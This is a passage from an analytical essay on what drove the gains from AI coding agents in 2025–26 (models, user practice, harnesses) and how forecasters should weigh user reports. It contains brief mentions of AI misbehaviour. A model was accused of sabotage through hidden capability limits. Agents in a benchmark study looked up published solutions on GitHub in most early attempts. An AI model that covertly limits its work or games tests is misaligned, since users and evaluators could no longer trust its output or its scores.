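| Opus 4.6 | +85% | +52% |
| Fake release, August 2025 | −21% | – |

It is hard to believe that Opus 4.5 cut output by a fifth or that Opus 4.6 then raised it by 85%. The fake release also had a larger estimated effect than two of the three real ones. The fake term is an imperfect control because it stays on until April 2026, including the months when the real models were in use. But if those models helped, they should have made its coefficient positive, and it was negative. The release terms must reflect something else that was changing at the company.

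The most likely candidate is the rapid growth in use. Average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Everyone at the company could use each new model from about the same date, so there was no comparison group without it. The logs don't record which model a developer used. Even if they did, it would be hard to separate the effect of a new model from the effect of heavier use, because people took up each release over several months while also using AI more. So we can't tell from the study whether there was a model jump in November.

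The share of pull requests that the company labeled as AI-authored rose most steeply after the release of Opus 4.5 and eventually reached about 90%. This fits accounts of people handing over most of their coding to AI that winter. But the share would also rise if agents became fashionable or the company campaigned for their use.

For the same reasons, the gain from accumulated use may include model improvements. The separate terms for each calendar month remove only effects that are equal for everyone, but a better model helps heavy users more. Suppose a new model halves the time that AI-assisted work takes. A developer who spends 80% of their time on such work can produce 1.67 times as much, while one who spends 20% can produce only 1.11 times as much. The heavy user has also accumulated far more AI-written lines, so the equation would count the difference as a gain from accumulated use,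 although neither developer has learned anything.

Having more work to do may also lead developers to use AI more. A developer who starts a big, well-defined project in October will write a lot of code with AI that month and open many pull requests in November. October's lines of code then predict November's output, but the project caused both. Using the previous month's total prevents November's lines from explaining November's output, but it doesn't help when a busy period lasts longer than a month. He and colleagues therefore treat the result as an association and rely on its direction more than its size.

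Some of the learning may also be the company's rather than its developers'. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Developers who spend less time waiting for colleagues to review their work can finish more of it without gaining any new skill. The researchers count this as part of the effect of adopting AI. They found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but that measure can miss problems that take months to appear.

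The extra output doesn't seem to come from splitting work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, though AI-written code may simply be longer. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. That fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down on large, mature projects, and Osmani's suspicion that enthusiasm for agents comes mostly from new projects.

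### Other groups of developers

Gains don't always build up with use. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) studied 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. It compared each engineer's weeks of Copilot use with the same person's weeks of no use, at similar amounts of time spent in code editors and web browsers. Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of light use, 39% more in moderate weeks and 41% more in heavy weeks.

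How much an engineer had used Copilot the week before made almost no difference. This is evidence against quick learning, in which each week of practice would noticeably improve the next. It is only weak evidence about slow learning, because a week is a small part of the practice someone accumulates over months. The study also leaves out Copilot's command-line agent and ends four weeks after the release of Opus 4.5.

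Heilman and colleagues ran several checks on the result. Using Microsoft's AI tools in Word or Excel didn't predict more pull requests, so weeks of general enthusiasm for AI don't explain the result. If a deadline shared by the whole team were the cause, an engineer's Copilot use would also have predicted a change in teammates' output, but it predicted little. The weak point is the measure of use, which includes the number of suggestions Copilot makes. Copilot offers suggestions as people type, so a week of writing new code will produce more of them than a week of reading old code or hunting a bug. That week of writing may also produce more pull requests, even if the suggestions are useless.

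*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a later study at Microsoft, partly tests Cherny's remark that newer colleagues use agents best. It found that engineers in their first year at the company had 11% higher odds of trying Copilot's command-line agent than those who had been there for 5 to 15 years. The groups in between, and those with more than 15 years, hardly differed from the 5-to-15-year group. If old habits keep experienced staff away from agents, the effect on who tries them is small. But years at Microsoft aren't the same as years of using AI, and this comparison doesn't show who got better results.

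In some data the gain fades. An earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor used the same design as the mandate study. According to Robbes and colleagues, it found that projects moved faster in the first two months after adoption, while their code grew more complex and triggered more warnings from automatic checks over time. Practice may make developers better at using agents while the code they have already produced makes their work harder. The net effect would then depend on how well they maintain the code.

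Older logs also show people deleting more as they write more. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 800 users of JetBrains code editors, half of whom used the company's AI assistant, from October 2022 to October 2024. On average, the AI users typed 587 more characters each month than the month before, compared with 75 for the others, and made 102 more deletions, compared with about 8. However, the AI group included only people who used the assistant every month from April 2024. People whose programming work was already growing may have been more likely to adopt it and keep using it.

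*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) reports the sharpest change of any of these studies. It examines which programming languages 5,346 GitHub users worked in before and after their first visible use of Claude Code. Before adoption, they worked in an average of 0.9 languages a month, counting months with no public work as zero. In the month of adoption, this average rose by 2.5. The increase shrank to 1.2 after one month and 0.7 after two, then faded toward zero.

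This is the opposite of the pattern in the mandate study, where the gain grew with time. Part of the reason is that the outcomes differ. Someone can use Rust for the first time only once, but can keep getting faster at it. An immediate jump also makes sense if the agent supplies the knowledge of the language and the user only has to describe and check the work.

About two-thirds of the initial increase remains when Quispe and Xu remove every commit that Claude helped to write, so the agent's own output doesn't explain all of the change. They also gave each developer a fake adoption date a year before the real one and found no effect, so their method passes the kind of check that the release terms in the mandate study failed. But this check can't rule out the most likely alternative, that people install Claude Code because they have just started a project in an unfamiliar language. Activity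 already rose somewhat in the month before adoption, as it would if the project came first.

Quispe and Xu measured the change in developers who adopted Claude Code between April and September 2025. If agents did help these developers work in languages they had never used, the agents were doing so months before Opus 4.5 came out. Karpathy was also already getting help from agents with Rust in October.

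## Studies that change the model and keep the users the same

Usage logs can't separate the effects of better models from those of more practiced users. Some researchers have separated them by changing the model while keeping the same users, or by giving similar people different models.

### Replaying old prompts on a new model

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured the model effect and the user effect separately, though for image models rather than coding agents. In December 2023 they showed each of 1,893 online participants a target image and asked them to reproduce it by writing at least ten prompts. Participants had up to 25 minutes, and the most successful fifth earned a bonus worth twice their basic pay. They were randomly assigned either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its stronger successor, DALL-E 3, and did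 not know which they were using.

The researchers used a neural network to score how similar the resulting images were to the target, with 1 as a perfect match. Participants with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average, or about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer and built on their earlier attempts more often, so part of the gain might have come from how they used the model.

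To find out how large that part was, Jahani and colleagues ran the saved prompts from both groups again on both models. If Q is the average similarity, the gain splits like this:

total gain = Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)

model effect = Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)

user effect = Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)

The model effect was 0.0084, or about 51% of the gain, and the user effect was 0.0079, or about 49%. The user effect's p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so the users' true share could be far from half.

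The split also depends on which change we count first. This table gives each combination's score relative to old prompts on the old model:

| | On DALL-E 2 | On DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written with DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written with DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

On DALL-E 2, the new prompts did only slightly better than the old ones, and the difference could be due to chance. If we change the prompts first, they contribute 0.0020, and the model then contributes the other 0.0144, or 88% of the total. So most of the user effect appeared only with the new model, presumably because DALL-E 3 could use details that DALL-E 2 ignored.

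This matters for the claim that agents were good enough long before programmers noticed. If coding works the same way, users' new habits could account for half of the winter's gains even if those habits would have been almost useless with the agents of early autumn. To show a deployment overhang, researchers would have to test the new habits on the old model.

The 49% may not hold for coding agents. Jahani and colleagues studied one change of model, and their participants adapted within a single session with a median length of 22 minutes. They could compare each image with the target as soon as it appeared, whereas a programmer may learn only weeks later that an agent's change was bad. Programmers also have more to learn, such as which jobs to delegate, how to set up tests, and how to run several agents at once. With months to practice, they might gain much more from adapting than the participants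 did. But they might gain less, since an agent can read a project's files to fill in what a short instruction leaves out, while DALL-E had only the prompt.

Replaying prompts is also harder with agents. Each prompt in the image experiment started afresh, but a programmer's third message usually responds to what the agent did after the second. If another model does something different, that third message may make no sense. Researchers can therefore replay opening instructions but not whole conversations.

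### Giving professionals weaker or stronger models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 language models or to no AI. Their tasks, such as revising a financial report or analyzing a statistical test, took about 26 minutes on average. They earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it 5 or higher out of 7. Everyone with a model had one practice attempt first, so the experiment measures how a better model affects the work of people who have hardly used it.

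People using a model released one year later finished tasks about 8% faster. At that rate, a release two months newer would save 1.4%, or about 20 seconds on a 25-minute task, which is too little to notice. On tasks that needed several steps with outside tools, like building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the saving was only 4.8% per year of model progress and could be due to chance. But participants worked in a chat window with limited tool access. Coding agents are useful largely because they can carry out such steps themselves, so this result is weak evidence about them.

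The grades are more relevant. On self-contained tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5 out of 7 and people with AI averaged 4.3, regardless of how good their model was. Merali also had the models do these tasks alone, and the strongest scored between 5 and 6. People using the strongest models therefore handed in worse work than the models produced without them. They could have scored up to 1.7 points higher by submitting the model's answer unchanged, about twice the 0.8 points they gained from having AI.

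This is a small example of a deployment overhang. The overhang grows as models improve, because leaving a weak model's draft unedited has no benefit. But the participants were new to both the tasks and the assigned model, and the experiment was too short to show whether they would have learned to edit less.

In Merali (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, 300 professional translators worked on 1,800 tasks, again with 13 models. A model trained with ten times as much computing power made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. So a better model sometimes does improve the quality of users' work. Less skilled translators gained four times as much, and weaker participants in the image experiment also gained more from the model itself.

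If this also holds in programming, experts may be slow to notice a better model on the work they do best. This fits Karpathy's experience in October, when agents helped him with Rust but not with nanochat.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Neither Merali nor Jahani's team studied people doing their own work. A government order in June 2026 gave researchers a chance to do that. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, then its best publicly available model, on 9 June. Three days later it disabled the model for all customers because the US government had ordered it to cut off access for foreign nationals, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. The older Opus 4.8 remained available.

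The change was abrupt. Willison (2026) ran a script that queried Fable 5 every minute, which got an answer at 6:57 p.m. Pacific time and an error at 6:59. The suspension ended on 1 July, a day after Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, treated this as a natural experiment, since everyone lost the model at once. Hua followed 297 developers who used Fable 5 in Claude Code during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua identified each developer's model from a line that names it in some pull requests. Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test built from changes to real software projects, and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%.

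The difference-in-differences model was:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀ × P0ᵢₜ + β₁ × P1ᵢₜ + β₃ × P3ᵢₜ + error

Y is 1 if a pull request that developer i opened on day t was merged within seven days, and 0 otherwise. αᵢ is the developer's usual merge rate, and γₜ accounts for whatever affected everyone that day. P0, P1 and P3 mark Fable 5 users' pull requests from the two weeks before the release, the three days the model was available before the suspension, and the two weeks after its return. The suspension period is the baseline, so (β₁ + β₃)/2 is the average benefit of access.

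That benefit was 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3. As a check, Hua compared the weeks before the release with the suspension, when nobody had Fable 5 either. The difference was −2.6 points (−6.2 to 1.1). The two groups may therefore not have followed quite the same trend, and an effect of one or two points would be hard to detect.

Another comparison in the same paper shows why it helps to follow the same people. On seven days after the suspension, 91.7% of pull requests naming Opus 4.8 were merged, compared with 89.2% of those naming Fable 5. Ranking the models by these figures would put the weaker one, Opus 4.8, first. When Hua compared pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and could be due to chance.

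Hua also studied 1,208 developers who switched models at one of five upgrades between April and September 2026. Each new model scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than the one it replaced, but the developers' merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2) between the week before the release and the week after. Because these developers chose to switch, this isn't a natural experiment like the suspension, but the result is much more precise. They had only days to learn the new model, so the change is close to a pure model effect.

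### Did better models get more work done?

The title of Hua's paper says that they didn't, but the merge rate is a poor measure of work done. Fable 5 users had a merge rate of 92.7% before the release and about 92% during the suspension, which left only 8 points to gain. The upper end of the interval, 4.3 points, would mean that Fable 5 prevented about half of the failures, so the suspension data are consistent with both a very helpful model and a useless one. This objection is weaker for the upgrade result, because about 5% of pull requests had failed to merge in time before the upgrades and the interval rules out a gain of more than 0.2 points.

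Most developers were also judging their own work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% of merges came from the author's own account, and 90% of pull requests had no approval from anyone else. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. A merge therefore mainly means the author considered the work finished. If a developer always corrects an agent until its code is good enough, the merge rate is 100% whether that takes an hour with the old model or 20 minutes with the new one.

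If developers spent the saved time on more work, they should merge more pull requests. The weekly number rose by 2.4% for those who upgraded, relative to those who didn't, but the interval runs from −4.9% to 10.2%. Five upgrades that each added 2.4% would together raise output by 13%, and five that each added 10.2% would raise it by 63%. So Hua's data don't rule out that users got considerably more done by the end of September than in April.

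Automatic checks give some independent evidence about quality. The share of pull requests that failed at least one check rose by 0.3 percentage points after the upgrades (−1.4 to 2.0). Developers therefore weren't opening noticeably cleaner pull requests, though they may have fixed the agent's mistakes before opening them.

The Fable 5 users also had little exposure to the model. During the first three days, 82% of their pull requests named it, but only 27% did after it returned. Hua adjusts for this by dividing the 1.4 points by 54 percentage points, the average difference in use. This gives a benefit of 2.7 points for each pull request that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to 8.0.

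The product was also changing. On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic dropped hidden limits on what Fable 5 would do, after researchers and developers had accused it of sabotage (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The model came back in July with new guardrails and limited access (Harvey, 2026, *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It*). Until 7 July, subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on it. In one of Anthropic's tests, one in five Fable 5 runs switched to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal, so people who selected Fable 5 may sometimes have received the older model's work.

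Developers could also choose which tasks to give each model. If they saved their hardest tasks for Fable 5, or did those tasks by hand while it was gone, its merge rate would understate how much it helped. Hua found little difference in the length of pull request descriptions or in the share of new features, but these are crude measures of difficulty. The share of these developers' pull requests with any Claude label also fell, from 16.5% in the first three days to 6.7% during the suspension, and we can't see which tool, if any, wrote the unlabeled ones.

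Hua therefore repeated the analysis on all of the developers' pull requests, labeled or not, and found a benefit of 0.5 points (−2.3 to 3.3). But only 14% of these pull requests named Fable 5 in its first three days, and 2% after its return. Even if the model had raised the merge rate of those pull requests by ten points, the overall average would have risen by less than one point.

### Why users valued a model that barely changed the merge rate

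In July, Willison (2026) wrote that many people had been "losing sleep" to get the most out of Fable 5 before Anthropic removed it from their subscriptions. This planned removal was a separate decision, prompted by a shortage of computing capacity, and Anthropic then dropped it for the $100 and $200 subscriptions. The developers who got the model back on 1 July had mixed reactions, according to Harvey.

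Users can be right to be enthusiastic about a model even if the merge rate stays flat. Someone may need the best model for only one job in twenty, while Opus 4.8 would have done the other nineteen equally well. The drop to 27% after the suspension fits this explanation, though the weekly allowance also gave people a reason to ration the model. Alternatively, the enthusiasts may have overestimated the benefit, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

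Hua's explanation is that developers mostly delegate work the older model can already do. Willison had drawn the same conclusion about his own tasks after switching back to Sonnet 4.5. Hua also cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, in which more than half said they could fully hand off no more than 20% of their work.

On this view, users benefit from a better model once they start asking for more, as the participants with DALL-E 3 did when they wrote longer prompts. Hua found no sign that developers gave the new models different work in the first week after an upgrade. A study this short would miss any gains that come after people learn what the model can do. Those gains would still depend on the model, even though they appear only when users change their behavior.

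The study also starts too late to settle what happened in November 2025, because pull requests rarely named a model before December. Hua's search found 5 that named Opus 4.5 in November and 654 in December. The earliest upgrade with enough data for an estimate is from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 in February. Judging by METR's measurements, that upgrade may have been a real jump. The merge rate rose by 1.7 points, but with only 54 developers, the interval runs from −5.2 to 8.5.

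An upgrade may also matter less once agents can do most of what people ask. Many users were probably just short of the point where delegation is worthwhile in autumn 2025, and well past it by summer 2026. An older upgrade did seem to make a difference. According to Hua, other researchers found that contributions to open-source Python packages rose after GitHub Copilot got a better model in June 2022, although they compared projects, not the same developers.

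### The harness as a third factor

The image experiment had a third group, whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote before they reached DALL-E 3. The participants weren't told about the rewriting, which often added details they hadn't asked for. This group scored only 0.0069 higher than the DALL-E 2 group, so the rewriting removed 58% of the gain from the better model. These participants were as skilled as the others and used the same image model as the group with unaltered DALL-E 3 prompts, but would have judged it much less of an improvement.

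A coding agent's harness also adds a lot of text to what the user types. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) gave the same one-line test prompt to 1,886 releases of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenCode, and recorded the first request each one sent to its model. In the latest releases, the user's line made up less than 0.1% of the text in that request. The rest was instructions, descriptions of tools and facts about the computer.

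About 29% of updates changed this built-in text, and a few large revisions accounted for half of the editing. Claude Code 2.1.69, for instance, replaced 18 tool descriptions with a single search tool, which cut the first request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next release restored the descriptions a day later. Someone who tried a new model that day was also trying a very different harness.

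Some of these instructions affect researchers' data directly. An instruction in Claude Code makes Claude add the co-author line that Hua relied on. Many early versions of Claude Code also included an instruction never to add comments to code unless asked, while recent ones include an instruction to match the surrounding code. Changing one sentence in the harness can therefore increase the number of lines programmers produce. Paixão and colleagues didn't test whether the changes made agents better or worse.

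Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested this for Qwen Code. They kept the model the same and ran 35 successive releases on the same 50 programming tasks, twice each. The share of solved tasks ranged from 23% to 39%, with no clear upward trend. Two runs of the same release had the same outcome on 87.7% of tasks, which implies that chance alone would spread 35 scores over about 10 points. The actual spread of 16 points suggests that some releases really were better than others, but by less than the difference in their raw scores. Meanwhile, the amount of text the model processed per task grew by over 70%. Users would have noticed higher costs or slower work, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues say that users usually blame the model for such problems.

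Different harnesses also perform more alike than their makers suggest. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs to measure how much scores varied by chance. No harness was best for every model. On a set of 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning one harness. On a larger set, most score differences between two harnesses were within 5 points.

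Models differed far more than harnesses did. In Claude Code, the weakest of the seven models passed 10 or 11 of the 45 hard tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37. But its predecessor, Opus 5, passed 35 or 36. A change of harness can hardly explain the difference between a weak model and a strong one, but it can easily matter as much as moving from one release to the next.

A harness can matter a lot when a job hits a limit. One model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, mainly because OpenCode didn't continue answers that reached the maximum length. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model very little room for its working history and changed only how the harness managed that history. When the harness shortened old tool results and intervened when work stalled, the model solved 72 of 169 tasks instead of 43. Better history management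 in late 2025 could also have helped users with long jobs without making a noticeable difference to users with short ones.

These effects also depend on which model runs in which harness. With one of Liu and Han's models, OpenCode did 14 points better than a simpler harness. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested three models in six harnesses and likewise found that results depend on the pairing. Testing the model and the harness separately would therefore miss part of the effect.

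Harness problems can also distort studies of model upgrades. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, at the start of a five-day quality problem in Claude Code. The merge rate of developers who switched that week fell by 4.1 points (−9.7 to 1.6), the largest drop of the five upgrades. The Claude Code problem may have caused some of that drop. Harness problems are less of a concern in the suspension study, because a change in Claude Code would have affected Fable 5 users and Opus 4.8 users on the same day.

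### A design that crosses all three

A trial that varies only the model and the user's experience would leave out the harness. Testing both an old and a new harness would bring the total to eight combinations. Researchers could do much of this testing with saved prompts. Novices and veterans would each write instructions for the same set of tasks, along with any guidance files for the agent. The researchers would then run each person's instructions and files with all four combinations of model and harness.

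Suppose the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| Instructions from | Old model, old harness | Old model, new harness | New model, old harness | New model, new harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 30% | 35% | 45% | 50% |
| Veterans | 35% | 45% | 55% | 70% |

Going from the worst combination to the best raises success by 40 points. The new model adds 15 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes last. The corresponding figures are 5 and 20 for experience, and 5 and 15 for the harness. The contributions depend on the order because each improvement makes the others more useful, so no single figure is correct. Averaged over all six orders, the model contributes about 19 points, experience 12 and the harness 9. Researchers should publish the whole table, since a programmer who wants to know whether practice would have helped in October needs the left-hand column rather than the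 average.

The experiment would have to be large. Liu and Han calculate that researchers would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time with 45 tasks, but could detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time with 445. Running 445 tasks twice in all eight combinations would take 7,120 runs, about twice as many as Ben Sghaier and colleagues did. The agents would also have to work offline, because in Liu and Han's early runs with internet access, two groups of models looked up the published solution on GitHub in 71% of attempts.

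Saved prompts can't capture everything that users learn. Hashimoto, for example, got much of his benefit from knowing which jobs to delegate. To measure this, researchers could show novices and veterans the same list of tasks, ask which ones they would give to an agent, and then run the agent on all of them. If veterans choose better, the agent should succeed more often on their picks than on the novices'. The agent's success rate on rejected tasks would also help measure the deployment overhang, if researchers count the time spent checking its work.

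Researchers would also need a smaller blind trial with live users to measure the time people spend correcting and reviewing, which a merge rate misses.

The old harnesses are still available. Paixão and colleagues got all but 25 of 1,911 past releases to start up and send a request. Outside researchers depend on Anthropic and OpenAI for access to the models of autumn 2025. The companies could also run the replay themselves, with their users' permission. If the instructions programmers wrote in January worked about as well with Sonnet 4.5 in an October version of Claude Code as they did originally, then most of what the programmers discovered over the winter had been available before Opus 4.5 came out.

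## How much weight forecasters should give to user reports

Nobody has run such a replay for the winter of 2025–26, so a forecaster who reads a burst of posts saying that agents suddenly work has to interpret them without one. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far the posts should change the forecaster's mind. The forecaster multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

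new odds = old odds × P(reports | jump) / P(reports | no jump)

In an example with made-up numbers, a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that the newest models are clearly above trend, or odds of 1 to 4. They think a jump would set off a wave of enthusiastic reports 80% of the time, and that steady progress, practice, holidays or fashion would set one off 40% of the time without a jump. The likelihood ratio is 2, so seeing a wave raises the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. Seeing no wave would lower the probability to 8%.

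The answer depends heavily on the 40% chance of a wave of reports without a jump. After several releases and a long holiday, that chance might be 70%, and the probability of a jump would rise only to 22%. If the chance were just 10%, the probability of a jump would rise to 67%.

"No jump" also covers very different situations. The table below splits it in two while keeping the overall figure of 40%:

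| What happened | Probability before | Chance of a wave | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models jumped above trend | 20% | 80% | 33% |
| Steady progress crossed a threshold | 30% | 70% | 44% |
| Neither | 50% | 22% | 23% |

The probability that agents became worth using for more kinds of work (the sum of the first two rows) rises from 50% to 77%. The reports therefore support the claim that agents became more useful much more strongly than the claim that the models jumped.

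### Why fifty reports can count as two

The example treats the whole wave of posts as one piece of evidence because counting each post separately would give an absurd result. If each post had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, treating 50 posts as independent would multiply the odds by about 9,100 and raise the probability from 20% to over 99.9%.

But posts aren't independent when they share a cause. If each pair of reports has a correlation of r, then n reports carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

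effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.5, 50 reports count as about two independent ones and would raise the probability from 20% to only 26%. Another 950 reports would hardly change this, since the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. At r = 0.1, 50 reports would count as about eight and raise the probability to 54%.

Nobody has measured r for posts about coding agents. Agreement caused by a real jump is what the forecaster is looking for, so r should include only agreement that would occur without one, for example because people had the same fortnight off, read the same posts by Karpathy, or saw the METR chart that came out on 19 December. Ten reports from people in different fields who don't read each other could therefore be worth more than a thousand from one social network.

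Forecasters' own changes of mind have the same problem. In November 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected new predictions from the AI Futures Project (a forecasting group), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Dwarkesh Patel and others. Many of these people were reacting to the same report, METR's assessment of Anthropic. Someone who counted each prediction as separate evidence of faster progress would be counting that report several times.

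### Which reports deserve more weight

A detail makes a report stronger evidence of a jump if it would be hard to explain otherwise. Several are worth checking:

- Did the user retry the same task on the old and new models? This rules out easier tasks as the explanation. It also makes a negative result informative, like Willison's when he went back to Sonnet 4.5.
- Did newcomers and veterans change their minds together? Newcomers have had no time to practice, so learning can't explain their results. Imitation still could.
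- Did the change follow a release? It should come within days of a user's switch to the new model. A change that comes during a holiday or after a popular post has an obvious alternative explanation.
- Do users of rival products agree? If so, one company's harness or marketing isn't responsible. The agreement is most convincing when the products got better models on different dates and users' opinions changed on those dates. If everyone changes their mind at once, a shared fashion is just as likely.
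- Did the user record earlier failures at the time? Karpathy's October interview is better evidence of what agents couldn't do than his February description of it.
- Does the user have a financial interest? Someone who sells an agent might praise a new version 95% of the time if it is a big improvement and 90% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06, which is almost worthless. The same goes for someone who calls every release a breakthrough.

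The December reports do well on some of these points. Karpathy had publicly described his earlier failures, and he thought that both Claude and Codex had improved. But the timing was bad, and he was giving the agents mostly different tasks from the ones they had failed at.

### Forecasting capability and forecasting impact

Forecasters of what models can do should weight measurements much more heavily than user reports, as long as the measurements still work. A standard way to combine two estimates is to weight them by their precision. METR's interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon spans a factor of 4.4 from end to end, and its interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12. Suppose, generously, that we could estimate a model's time horizon from user reports to within a factor of five either way. The reports should then get about 17% of the weight for Opus 4.5 and 38% for Opus 4.6. For time horizons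 above 16 hours, where METR called its old suite unreliable, reports should get most of the weight.

Reports are also useful for work that benchmarks cover poorly. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Tasks that a computer can check are easier both to test and to train on, so benchmark scores may improve faster than performance on other work. Forecasters need reports from people who do that other work, including reports that nothing has changed.

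Economic forecasts need to account for users learning to get more out of AI. A pro user's comment like "I finally learned how to use this" is weak evidence about the model, but it suggests that other people could gain too. If programmers now get 20% more done with an agent and would get 50% more done after a year's practice, their output would keep rising even if companies stopped releasing models. This deployment overhang is a reason to forecast more growth even if AI doesn't improve.

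Economic data also need careful reading, because the combined revenue growth of AI companies can speed up for years even when each company grows at a steady rate. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold early in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. If they grow steadily at 3.5-fold and 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in a year that Anthropic starts with a tenth of the total, and 6.8-fold in a year that it starts with half.

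### What changed forecasters' minds in 2026

Ajeya Cotra of METR found within a month that her January forecasts were too low. Her median forecast for the best models' 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. In her March post on Planned Obsolescence, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. She based the change mainly on METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, although she didn't take the exact number literally. She also cited demonstrations in which agents wrote a web browser or a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months.

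In November, the best models had a time horizon of about one work week on METR's new suite. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 50 hours by the end of the year, which is twice her January median and half of her March guess. The comparison is rough because the suites differ. But it suggests that she was right to raise her forecast and raised it too far, even though she relied on measurements rather than enthusiastic posts.

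The AI Futures Project also relied mostly on METR. It forecasts when AI companies will reach the "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had used a doubling time of 5.5 months for METR's horizons, and they shortened it to 4 and 4.5 months. They also noted that Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

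One of the inputs was more like a user report. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

The forecasters gave little weight to AI company researchers who said that automated research was coming soon, since many other researchers expected it later. But they still counted these predictions as slight evidence for an Automated Coder by 2029, reasoning that if nobody at the companies expected one by then, that would be good evidence against it.

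### From lines of code to faster research

Kwa's July estimate of how much coding agents speed up research at Anthropic starts from the eightfold rise in its code output, not from researchers' opinions. In the simplest version of his model:

U = M^β

M is the increase in code output, and β is the share of research time that people spent coding before AI. U is the researcher uplift, where a value of 2 means that AI helps as much as if researchers did everything twice as fast. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.83.

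The result hardly changes whether coding can partly replace other research work or researchers need both. In the first case, people shift their time towards coding, so a smaller speedup per hour can explain eight times as much code. In the second, they spend less time coding, so the speedup per hour must have been larger. These effects nearly cancel out when output has grown about eightfold, leaving U between 2.75 and 2.91. Kwa also considers that AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which would lower U to between 2.33 and 2.66. He settles on about 2.5.

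The share of time spent coding matters more. Kwa uses 50% because people he asked found it reasonable. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if the share is 30%.

Commenting on a draft, Nate Rush of METR said that an uplift of 2 was plausible, but that one metric couldn't justify such a large change of view. He suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of it might have very little value. Real output would then have grown about 2.5-fold, and the formula would give an uplift of 1.6. A reader of Kwa's post added that quick coding lets a team test more product ideas, but it finds good ones about as often as before.

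Using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa estimates that even an uplift of 2.83 would make overall AI research only about 1.77 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. So even if a programmer truthfully reports a threefold gain, AI progress would speed up by much less than that.

### Extrapolating from staff surveys

In August, the AI Futures Project began to use testimony much more directly by adding a method based on coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives to software engineers at AI companies. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported speedup rose from 1.25 times with Sonnet 4.5 to 4 times with Mythos Preview seven months later. The part above 1 grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months.

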